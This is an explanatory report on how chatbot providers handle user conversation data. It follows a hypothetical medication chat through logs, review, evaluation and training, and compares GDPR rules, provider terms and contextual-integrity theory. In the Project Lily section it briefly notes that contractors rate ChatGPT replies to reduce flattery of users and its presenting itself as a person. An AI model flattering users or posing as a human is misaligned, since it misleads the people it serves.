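# Enforcing purpose limits on user interaction data in AI training and evaluation

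## The route of a conversation from chat service to training and testing

Interaction data is what people type into an AI service, upload to it and receive from it, along with the feedback and technical metadata the service records. A provider has to process this data to answer the user. Providers often want to use it again, because real conversations show what people ask for and where the current model goes wrong. This second use is either training, which changes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), or evaluation, which measures how a model behaves without changing the weights.

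A purpose limit is a rule that data collected for one stated use may not go to other, incompatible uses. Data protection law contains such a rule, business contracts often add their own, and consumer services offer a setting with a similar effect. Enforcing the rule means finding every place a conversation went, and it may have passed through half a dozen systems by the time anyone assembles a training set. That route is the first factor in whether a provider can technically guarantee that a conversation collected to provide the chat service stays out of training and evaluation, and in what evidence could show that it did.

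### One conversation, followed through the system

A hypothetical user has switched off the setting that lets a chatbot's provider train on her conversations. She has just started taking a blood-pressure tablet and asks whether she can still take ibuprofen. She uploads a photo of the pharmacy label, which shows her name, the drug, the dose and the prescribing doctor. The chatbot warns that ibuprofen can make the tablet less effective and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist.

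The map below combines disclosures by OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) with ordinary engineering practice, so it may not exactly match any one company's system. Derived data means anything computed from the conversation. The later rows show what would appear if the record reached those stages.

| Stage | Copy of the conversation | Derived data and metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Chat history, stored photo | The answer, text read off the label, summaries |
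| Logs | Fragments in crash and debug records | Timings, device details |
| Backups | Conversation and photo | Nothing new |
| Abuse monitoring | Separate safety log | Classifier scores |
| Human review | The version a reviewer sees | Grades, notes, a suggested better answer |
| Analytics | Usually none | Usage counts, topic labels, anonymised extracts |
| Evaluation sets | The question and any earlier turns | New models' answers, error rates |
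| Preference data | The question with rival answers | Rankings, and a model that predicts them |
| Fine-tuning | An example in a training file | Adjusted weights |
| Pretraining | A passage in a huge body of text | The weights of a new base model |

The chat service alone stores more than the visible exchange. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists chat summaries, "personalised insights" and the model's thinking steps among the things the company collects, together with interaction logs, performance metrics and crash data. By the time the user has read her answer, the name of her drug may be in the chat history, a summary, the model's saved reasoning and, if something crashed, a debug record.

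Chats are still stored for a time when the history is switched off. Google keeps them for 72 hours, partly so that it still has them if a system fails. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and unlinked them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Once a chat is de-identified, the company can no longer easily identify it as the user's, so it cannot apply a deletion request or a later change of setting to that copy.

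Providers also copy conversations for abuse monitoring and keep these copies for a different length of time. For certain business customers, OpenAI encrypts the abuse-monitoring logs and bars human reviewers from them unless the law requires otherwise. An automated filter might flag a chat that includes a question about drugs, for example. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives retention periods of up to two years for flagged text and up to seven years for the classifier's scores, so the scores can remain after the text is deleted.

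Human review continues after an opt-out too, for narrower reasons. OpenAI's staff and contractors stop reviewing the chat for model improvement, but may still read it to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or handle a legal matter. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not remove identifying details in the chat itself, such as a name on a pharmacy label. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her own copy. Its settings also do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services.

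The opt-out should keep the record out of the evaluation set, and in one well-described case it did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes replay evaluation, in which OpenAI's newer models answered real past conversations again. The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. It left out conversations with file attachments because the software could not handle them. The medication chat would therefore have been excluded both because the user had opted out and because she had attached a photo. If better software could handle attachments, only the opt-out would keep her chat out of the evaluation set.

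Preference data records which of several answers people prefer, and developers use it to train models to produce more answers of that kind. Users supply some of this data through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, pressing one can make the entire conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small, chosen set of examples. In pretraining, which comes earlier and is far larger, the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and every version built on that base inherits the result. *Personal data management in AI systems in practice*, a training text on an EU code site, describes an operator monitoring users' inputs and outputs and later adding them to the raw data for another round of training. After that training, the model has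 no separate record to delete because many records have shaped its weights together.

### Why evaluation also shapes the model

During training, software repeatedly gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Evaluation measures the output without changing the weights. In the replay method, Williams and colleagues cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages, discarded the old answer and had the candidate model write a new one. Another model then graded the new answer for a particular kind of misbehaviour. If 20 answers in 100,000 show it, the forecast for real use is also 20 in 100,000.

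That makes evaluation look like the harmless half of reuse. But developers run evaluations in order to act on them. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company reports that it has already used the method's findings during model development to guide mitigations and release decisions. Suppose a replay of medication questions shows that a candidate model plays down drug interactions. The developers write new training examples about drug interactions, and the next version gives better warnings. No word of anyone's chat entered the training set, and yet the weights differ from what they would have been without those chats. (One conversation among 1.3 million barely moves an average. One alarming answer that somebody reads in full can move quite a lot.)

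Test items can also end up in training sets, which researchers call contamination. This spoils the test, since a model that has practised on the questions will score well whether or not it has improved in general. If the items are user conversations permitted only for evaluation, it also breaks the purpose limit. Testing and training are often closely linked. Google's reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and also suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve later responses, so one review produces both a grade and a training target. When business customers choose to share their data, a single permission lets OpenAI use it to spot usage patterns, measure quality, and carry out future evaluation and training. OpenAI also keeps a test set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and a developer who wants to train the misbehaviour away would have good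 reason to use the same prompts. None of these examples documents a test conversation entering training by accident. But a limit that restricts training and leaves evaluation open depends on keeping the two uses separate, and people have everyday reasons to combine them.

### The legal rule

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), makes purpose limitation a legal duty. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing incompatible with those purposes. Further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics does not count as incompatible if the organisation applies the safeguards in Article 89(1).

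Article 6(4) contains the compatibility test. It applies when an organisation wants to use data for a new purpose and has neither the person's consent nor a suitable law behind it. The organisation must then consider, among other things:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation;
- the nature of the data, including whether it belongs to a specially protected category;
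- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The article doesn't specify how to weigh these factors, so people can disagree about the result. For the medication chat, most of them count against treating training as a compatible purpose. The two purposes are loosely linked, since a better model gives better answers about tablets. But the user came for help and had already refused training, health data is specially protected, strangers might read the label, and removing account details still leaves her name visible in the picture. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a rougher test in *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, updated in March 2026. Under that test, a new purpose is likely to be incompatible if it is very different from the original, would be unexpected, or would have an unjustified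 impact. Training on this chat would almost certainly be unexpected, because the user had opted out.

A provider can avoid the test by naming training as a purpose from the start. Training is then not a *further* use, so Article 6(4) does not apply, and the dispute is over whether the stated purpose was specific enough. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, doubt that "machine learning" by itself can qualify. The ICO likewise warned in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that developers who rely on a purpose as broad as developing a generative AI model will struggle to explain what it covers. A user who has opted out has a simpler argument, because the provider has told her that training is not one of the purposes for her data.

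The ICO went further in that consultation: it considers developing a generative AI model and developing an application based on it to be different purposes, even when one company does both. A chat service is an application in this sense, so using its conversations to develop the next core model changes the purpose, even within the same company. The ICO presented this as "emerging thinking", so it is a good guide to the regulator's leanings but carries less weight than a ruling. Funta and Kohlenz, writing about customer data in sales, make finer distinctions and treat training, validation and application as legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. On their account, a provider could not assume that permission to serve a user, or even to train on her data, also covers testing.

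The EU rules may change. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that member states had agreed a position on GDPR amendments that would clarify the lawful ground for using personal data in AI training. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the amendments were not law.

### What a guarantee can mean

Providers' statements about excluded data sound alike but have very different backing. The weakest backing is a promise. For example, OpenAI tells users that it will not train on new conversations once they opt out. That may well be true, and a false statement would expose the company to regulators and courts, but users cannot verify it themselves.

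An internal control prevents the forbidden use as long as staff follow the rules and the code works as intended. OpenAI limits access to user content to authorised people who need it, and logs that access. The permission filter in the replay study is another control. Such controls can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, an opt-out might be stored as a flag on the user's account but not on the copies of conversations in the abuse-monitoring log. If an engineer builds a test set of risky medical answers from that log, the filter won't block the opted-out conversations, and the access log will show only routine work by an authorised employee.

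The highest grade is for claims that outsiders can check, where someone who trusts neither the staff nor the code can test the claim and has a good chance of catching a false one. The evidence could come from remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about exactly which program is running on it, or from membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. Even a sound check has a limited scope, so proof that one server runs a program that discards chats doesn't show whether a different server holds a backup.

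### "Not used" and "no influence"

Anyone asking for a guarantee has to decide whether it should cover the history of a process ("this record was not used") or the finished model ("this model carries no influence from it"). People often treat these two claims as the same.

Here *z* is the medication chat, *D* is the training set and *A* is the training procedure. The first claim is that *z* is not in *D* (a stricter version adds that nothing computed from *z* is in *D* either). The second claim is that *A* produces the same model it would have produced if *z* had never existed. Because training involves chance, the second claim means that the distribution of models *A* could produce is the same with or without the chat.

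For practical purposes, either claim can hold without the other. The chat can stay out of *D* and still affect the model if a test result based on it changes what the developers train on next. It can also be in *D*, one line among billions, and leave no trace that any test could find. The provider has then broken its word, even though the model looks the same as it would have without the chat. Showing that the chat was not in *D* requires a complete record of what went into training, including copies that had lost their labels. To show that the chat did not affect the model, there must be some way to compare the model with one developed without the chat, which nobody built.

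The difference between the two is clearest when a user opts out late. When she turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using her earlier and later chats for future training, but they remain in training runs already in progress and in models it has already trained. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) lists, among the main obstacles to applying purpose limitation, the lack of practical ways to remove personal data from trained models without considerable expense and environmental harm. If the woman with the blood-pressure tablets had asked her question with the setting on and switched it off a month later, Anthropic's terms would keep the chat out of the next training run. But if a model had already trained on the chat, it would be false to say the chat was "not used", and nobody could promise that it had "no influence" on that model.

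## What providers' terms and the law exclude, and what they still allow

An opt-out excludes only the data the provider has agreed to exclude, which is often less than the setting's label suggests. Providers state in their terms and help pages which conversations count as excluded, and engineers need that decision before they can write a filter to keep those conversations out of a training set. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms and help pages.

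| Accounts | Training by default | What training can still use | Testing new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes | Conversations the user has rated | Unmentioned |
| Claude, personal | Yes | Rated conversations and those flagged for safety | Permitted for rated and flagged conversations, unmentioned for other opted-out ones |
| OpenAI, business | No | Data the organisation chooses to share | Permitted for shared data, otherwise unmentioned |
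| Anthropic, business | No | Data the customer chooses to share | Unmentioned, though a confidentiality clause probably rules it out |

### What the switch reaches

OpenAI's opt-out promise covers only new conversations, so the company may still train on a user's older ChatGPT chats. Anthropic's promise also excludes stored Claude chats from future training runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic also let users exclude individual conversations. OpenAI does not use Temporary Chats to improve its models, but if a user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's settings. Anthropic does not train on Incognito chats, even when the account-wide setting allows training. However, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on the full environment in which it works, and opting out in ChatGPT or the privacy portal does not change that control.

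Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had switched this on. Its August 2025 privacy policy allowed training unless the user switched it off. Wheeler recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described it as giving users a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up, and after October 8 they could not keep using Claude until they chose. That is fairer than leaving a default in a settings menu that users may never open. But the contract permits training until the user refuses, so "opt-out" is the more accurate description.

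The new rules covered new and resumed chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, usable data includes the entire related conversation, so adding one line to an old chat could apparently bring all of it into the training pipeline. A filter based on message dates would leave out older messages that a filter based on last activity would include. The same page excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the chat. This exclusion is sensible, but it requires software that can distinguish pasted text from fetched text.

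Retention depends on the same setting. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep her chats in de-identified form for up to five years. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised a 30-day retention period for users who refuse, but according to its current help page, the 30 days start when a user deletes a chat. Chats that these users don't delete can therefore stay on the company's servers for much longer than a month.

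### Conversations flagged for safety

Anthropic keeps the right to use flagged conversations after a user opts out, but its documents describe that right differently. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the version for UK residents, state that "Even if you opt out, we will use Materials for model training", where "Materials" covers what the user submits and what Claude produces. This applies when the user has given feedback, or when the material is "flagged for safety review to improve our ability to detect harmful content", to enforce the company's policies, or to "advance our safety research".

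Anthropic's policy on how it trains its models lists chats flagged for violating its usage policy as a source of training data, alongside web pages and purchased datasets. The company may use personal information from any of these sources at any stage the policy describes, including pretraining and the later training that makes Claude helpful and safe. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* appears narrower. Under it, the company may use flagged chats to get better at detecting and enforcing against violations, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team", which might mean that a flagged chat trains a filter but not Claude. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* adds safety research to these uses.

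The most natural reading is that Anthropic has reserved the right to train Claude on flagged chats but may in practice use them only for a safety filter. The difference matters for checking compliance. If flagged chats go only to a safety filter, finding an opted-out chat in Claude's training data would be evidence of a breach. If they may also go into Claude, a checker would first have to establish that no classifier had flagged the chat.

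There is a good argument for some exception. People who use a chatbot to plan fraud have good reason to opt out, so the conversations of consenting users would contain few examples for training a detector. That supports training detectors on flagged chats. It gives much less support to training a general-purpose model on them, and it does little to justify using chats the classifier flagged by mistake. The chat of the user with the blood-pressure tablets might be one of these, if the classifier mistook her question for one about misusing drugs.

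Wheeler had already noted both exceptions in August 2025, although ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written comparison of successive versions, presents them as an expansion in the July 2026 privacy policy. OpenAI does not list training on flagged chats as an exception to its opt-out. It is hard to tell from outside whether the two companies' practices differ or Anthropic has only disclosed more.

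Feedback is a simpler exception and easier to trigger by accident. When a user presses thumbs-down on a reply, Anthropic and OpenAI treat the whole conversation as available for training, though she may think she is complaining about only that reply. Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years, unlinked from her user ID.

### Whether "we do not train" covers testing

A company can keep a promise not to train on a conversation and still use the conversation to test every model it builds, so the wording around the promise matters.

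OpenAI describes what its consumer setting controls in two ways: training on the user's content and improving model performance. Evaluation fits easily under the second description but not the first. In its replay study, OpenAI followed the broader description and used only conversations from people who allowed model improvement, but that does not commit it to doing the same in later studies.

Anthropic's consumer contract has a similar ambiguity. The company may use conversations "to provide, maintain, and improve the Services, including training our models", unless the user opts out of training. Training is only one kind of improvement in that sentence, so Anthropic could argue that testing next year's model on an opted-out chat is still allowed because it improves the service without training a model. The user could reply that the setting she turned off is labelled "Help Improve our AI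 models". She probably has the stronger argument, at least in the UK, where the Consumer Rights Act resolves ambiguous consumer terms in the consumer's favour. It would still be better if the contract mentioned testing.

Anthropic does use that word in its policy on model training. The stages it describes include stress-testing models and running them on fixed sets of questions, and how long it keeps personal data depends partly on how long it needs the data for training and testing. The policy covers chats that users submitted as feedback or opted in, as well as flagged chats. It neither permits nor prohibits testing on other chats from users who opted out.

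Business customers get a firmer promise in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services". That sentence doesn't mention testing, but another clause makes customer content confidential and lets Anthropic use confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the agreement. Building a test set for an unreleased model is hard to describe as either. Checking that an update has not broken a service the customer already pays for is a closer case, because Anthropic could reasonably call it part of providing that service.

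Customers can waive some of this protection. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business that joins the Development Partner Program lets Anthropic use the business's data in connection with Anthropic's products, including for training, which is broad enough to cover testing. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may also retain data and carry out safety reviews even where it has agreed to zero data retention (not storing prompts and responses after processing). OpenAI includes evaluation in the permission it asks of business customers who share data, which suggests that it thinks it needs permission.

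### The other large providers

The broadest comparison is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), in which King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect whatever a new user would see. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

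They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, once Anthropic had switched to doing so. The companies generally excluded paying business customers' data by default, while consumers had to find a way to opt out, if there was one.

Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, the terms varied a good deal in 2025:

- Microsoft offered an opt-out for Copilot. It excluded the contents of uploaded files, removed names and contact details before training, and did not train on signed-in users under 18.
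- Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, which users could change to three or 36 months. It trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.
- Meta gave no clear way to opt out and kept information for as long as it needed it. It also trained on posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not on private messages.

These findings are based on companies' written statements, which are often vague. King and colleagues assume that a company that says it "may train" on user data does so unless it explicitly rules this out. This is a prudent assumption for users, but the wording is weak evidence of what the company actually does. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. They also found that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but this is partly an inference from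 missing information, since three of the four had not addressed the question.

The study is inconsistent in places. According to the text, Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but the summary table lists an opt-out. The study also states in one place that Google may train on uploaded images and in another that it does not. These may be editing errors, or they may reflect how hard the documents are to read, since the researchers had to piece together OpenAI's rules alone from six documents. They did not report on testing as a separate use, so their comparison does not show whether Google, Microsoft or Meta excluded testing.

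### People who read the chats

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors could see whole conversations but not usernames. They critiqued the chatbot's replies, partly to make it flatter users less and stop it presenting itself as a person. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

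Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI removes personal information with a model called Privacy Filter. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. The reviewers can also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the user has used the chatbot for before and roughly where they live.

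That summary could reveal information from chats the user had excluded from training. Suppose the woman asks about her tablets with the training setting off, then months later switches it on and asks for a recipe. The recipe chat can now be selected for review. If ChatGPT has remembered her blood pressure, a contractor reviewing that chat might read about it in the summary, even though the earlier conversation was never selected. Neither article reports that this has happened. To prevent it, OpenAI would have to track which chats each memory came from, because a filter that checks only the conversation under review would not catch the remembered information.

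Whether OpenAI had told its users about human review is disputed. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told them, but pointed to a help page after the article was published. King and colleagues had found human review mentioned in OpenAI's documents more than a year earlier, so the information was public. But someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't know about it. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for people who have the training setting on.

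European law puts the duty to explain this on the company that collects the data. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the duty applies before any transfer and is judged from the collecting company's point of view. Hiding usernames from contractors therefore does not relieve OpenAI of this duty. It may also do little to keep users anonymous. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

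### What the law adds

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. King and colleagues count three companies, none of them developers of large language models, that the agency had ordered to delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it.

The closest precedent for a chatbot is a case about Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, partly to improve its speech recognition, and of keeping written transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the data. Amazon denied breaking the law and paid $25 million to settle. The settlement also barred it from creating or improving products with voice data that customers had asked it to delete. The transcripts apply most directly to chatbots because they were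 derived copies, stored in databases that Amazon's deletion process did not reach.

European regulators have also taken action against AI developers themselves. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection authority took the social network X to court for using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected that spring and summer, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the reuse was lawful. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million. Constantin reports that €9 million of this was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the fine is evidence of how the regulator interprets the law but doesn't settle what the law requires.

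The GDPR amendments still under negotiation in October 2026 might help users as well as developers. The European Commission's original proposal would give developers a clearer legal basis for AI training and give users an unconditional right to object. If that right survives, users' ability to opt out would no longer depend on what each company chooses to offer.

Courts can also force a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have erased, as part of the copyright suit brought by *The New York Times* and others. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. Until then, when users deleted a chat, they could no longer see it, but OpenAI kept a copy. A preservation order does not permit a company to train on the data, but only the company's internal controls keep the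 preserved records out of a training set. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to keep chats when the law requires it or to resolve disputes.

Disclosure laws require less than regulators or courts do. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long. It lists as one source information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which puts a user's medical question in the same category as an exercise written by a paid employee. OpenAI gives the size of its datasets as trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and mentions the opt-out, but it doesn't give the number of conversations or explain what happens to rated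 ones. The summary supports King and colleagues' earlier prediction that the law would do little for transparency because it requires only summaries and is hard to enforce.

Unusually, the California statute defines training to include testing and validation, so a developer that evaluates models on user conversations should arguably disclose those datasets too. In its summary, OpenAI refers throughout to data used to "develop" its systems and does not list test sets separately. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, and providers must state in the Commission's template whether they trained on users' interactions with their models or with their other products. The template is about training, so a company could answer "no" and still test each new model on its users' chats.

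## Contextual integrity as a test of which reuse is acceptable

Providers' terms and the law leave a lot of reuse open, especially testing, so they don't settle what a purpose limit ought to forbid. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, is one way to decide. She introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. Cameras and loyalty cards record things people do in the open, so a theory that protects only secrets gives little reason to object to them. Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice". She argued that each social setting has norms about what information people may gather there and where it may go next, and that breaking those norms violates privacy even if nobody reveals a secret.

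In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum argues that people care most about whether personal information flows appropriately. She rejects the view that privacy is a right to control that information or restrict access to it. By her reasoning, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor has given up no privacy, and a chatbot company doesn't violate a user's privacy by receiving her question about ibuprofen. Whether reusing the question violates her privacy depends on the norms governing that use.

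### Four flows of the medication chat

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. An analyst has to specify all five, because people fill any gap with different assumptions. Senders and recipients are identified by role, so a doctor who learns of someone's high blood pressure while treating him is a different recipient from the same doctor interviewing him for a job.

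Here are the five parameters for the chat about blood-pressure tablets:

| | Answering | Abuse monitoring | Evaluation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The chat service | The chat service | The chat service |
| Recipient | The service, as adviser | A safety filter, sometimes a safety reviewer | Test software, sometimes a human grader | Training software and, through the model, possibly its later users |
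| Subject | The user and her doctor | The same | The same | The same |
| Type | Question, drug, dose, names | The same, plus a risk score | The question, plus new answers | The question, plus a preferred answer |
| Transmission principle | In order to get an answer | As a condition of using the service | With permission to improve models | With permission, and in practice irrevocably |

Abuse monitoring changes the recipient from an adviser to an enforcer, and the user has no say in it. This change can at least be compared with a familiar norm, since pharmacists also watch for people trying to obtain drugs to misuse.

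Evaluation can be acceptable where training is not, because the two differ mainly in who might end up with the information. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that training a public model on text that people did not mean to share so widely violates the expectations under which they shared it. Models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them, so strangers could read them. If test software instead uses a chat to evaluate a model and passes on only an error rate, no stranger learns anything about the user.

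The order can also reverse. If a contractor reads the pharmacy label to grade an answer, a stranger learns the user's name and prescription, while a training run over billions of lines might never reveal either to anyone.

A provider could object that reusing a chat internally is not a flow, because the chat never leaves the company. One reply is that the recipient's role has changed from running a service to developing a product. A more direct reply is to add use as a sixth parameter, as the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to do. In 2019 she wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even where rules would have barred that firm from sending it. The extra parameter seems essential for purpose limits, since most of the reuse they address happens inside one company.

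### When a flow breaks a norm

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, but a new information flow can still be justified. The analyst compares the old practice with the new one on three levels: the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context itself.

The last of these is the most distinctive. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. A user who learns that her pharmacy label could enter a training set might likewise leave out the drug's name next time and get worse advice. But the purposes of healthcare can also weigh against a patient's preference, as when doctors share information with public health officials to contain a disease. A test that detects when a model understates the risk of drug interactions similarly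 protects other patients.

That makes evaluation easier to justify than training, because once developers find the error, they can correct it without training on her chat. The argument is weaker for testing on chats from people who have refused, since consenting users' chats may well expose the same error.

### Turning a norm into a rule

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) translates parts of the theory into formal logic. The logic can express many requirements of US privacy law, including ones about what people did earlier or must do later. A follow-up, *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues), describes a fuller version that covers all the privacy rules in two US laws, HIPAA for health information and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial information. Some norms grant permission and others impose conditions.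 A transfer complies if it satisfies at least one applicable permission and every applicable condition.

One of their examples lets a hospital send health information only to the patient's own doctor for treatment, or with the patient's earlier consent. The same rule, adapted to a chatbot, looks like this in simplified notation:

```
IF    send(p, r, m, t)  AND  about(m, u, health)
THEN  [ role(r, adviser to u, t)  AND  purpose(m, answering u) ]
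      OR  [ u consented to this transfer before t ]
```

Here *p* sends message *m* to *r* at time *t*, and the message contains health information about user *u*. The user's original question passes the test because the chat service acts as an adviser and needs the message to answer. A transfer to the training team fails unless the user has agreed to it. Abuse monitoring would need its own permission, and the opt-out would be a condition that blocks any transfer for training if the user's latest choice before *t* was to refuse.

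Software can apply this rule only if each message is tagged with its subject and type, each recipient has a recorded role, and every transfer and consent has a date. A provider can keep all of that in databases. The purpose is harder to supply, so Datta and colleagues leave it to a human expert, and their software marks each purpose as "unknown" until the expert decides. The software checks the conditions it can from the logs and leaves the rest to an auditor. In tests on simulated logs, this worked for the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule. The method is mainly for audits, though, and an audit that finds a forbidden chat after a training run comes too late for that model. The software can also check a proposed action in advance, which would suit a training pipeline better.

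Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, tried to define purpose precisely enough for software. On their definition, an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. Suppose a hospital doctor sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for a special test. Sending it fits a plan for treatment if the test could improve the diagnosis. Otherwise it is redundant for treatment, and an auditor has reason to suspect that the doctor did it for profit. This definition matched survey participants' understanding of "purpose" much better than the earlier one, under which an action only had to serve the purpose.

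Logs may still leave the purpose of an action unclear. An engineer who copies risky medical chats into a folder could be improving the abuse filter or building a test set, and both start with the same copy. Software can use a purpose label, a machine-readable list of permitted uses, to determine what the engineer may do with the chats, but not what she intends to do.

Tschantz and colleagues also distinguish "not-for" rules, which forbid a particular purpose, from "only-for" rules, which forbid every purpose except those they list. "We do not train on your chats" is a not-for rule, so it does not forbid testing. A rule that allows chats to be used only for answering users and monitoring abuse would forbid testing without mentioning it.

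### What users expect

This test assumes that norms already exist. Commercial chatbots are only a few years old, their makers set different defaults for reusing user data, and Anthropic reversed its own in 2025. Nissenbaum concedes that a new technology may have no established norm to compare against. She then recommends mapping the information flow and going straight to the three levels of evaluation. This is workable, but it gives up the presumption in favour of existing practice, which was the easiest part of the theory to apply.

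It is unclear which context the medication chat belongs to, because the user is asking a software company the kind of question a patient would ask. Healthcare norms would require confidentiality, while commercial software norms allow more use of data for product improvement. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) warns against conceiving of the internet as a mainly commercial enterprise, which favours the healthcare reading. But the theory has no settled procedure for deciding. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (Tschantz and Nissenbaum, 2023), a project report, acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

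Surveys give some idea of where the norms might settle. In an experiment described in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 American ChatGPT users judged hypothetical transfers of chat histories, and 82% of them considered chatbot conversations sensitive. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the survey to test whether language models can predict people's privacy choices, reports that the ratings depended especially on the recipient and the purpose. Consent and anonymisation raised the ratings but did not fully make up for a sensitive combination of recipient and purpose. The effect of purpose supports including use in the theory of contextual integrity. The survey is weaker evidence on evaluation, because the recipients included insurers, hospitals and governments, and the listed purposes included training future models but not testing a company's next one.

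People also raise the subject unprompted. For *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh collected about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum and used a classifier to find those about security or privacy, which made up only 1.2% of the total. Of these, 43.7% concerned what data companies collect and why, and 22.5% concerned how companies use it, particularly for training or sharing with third parties. Some people posted that they were resigned to it.

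Many users don't trust or understand the controls they have. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) questioned whether a training opt-out really stops training. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which few people used the privacy controls and many misunderstood what opting out and deleting data would do. Users' expectations are therefore an awkward guide to which reuse is acceptable, because a user who expects the company to ignore her choice has not agreed to let it do so.

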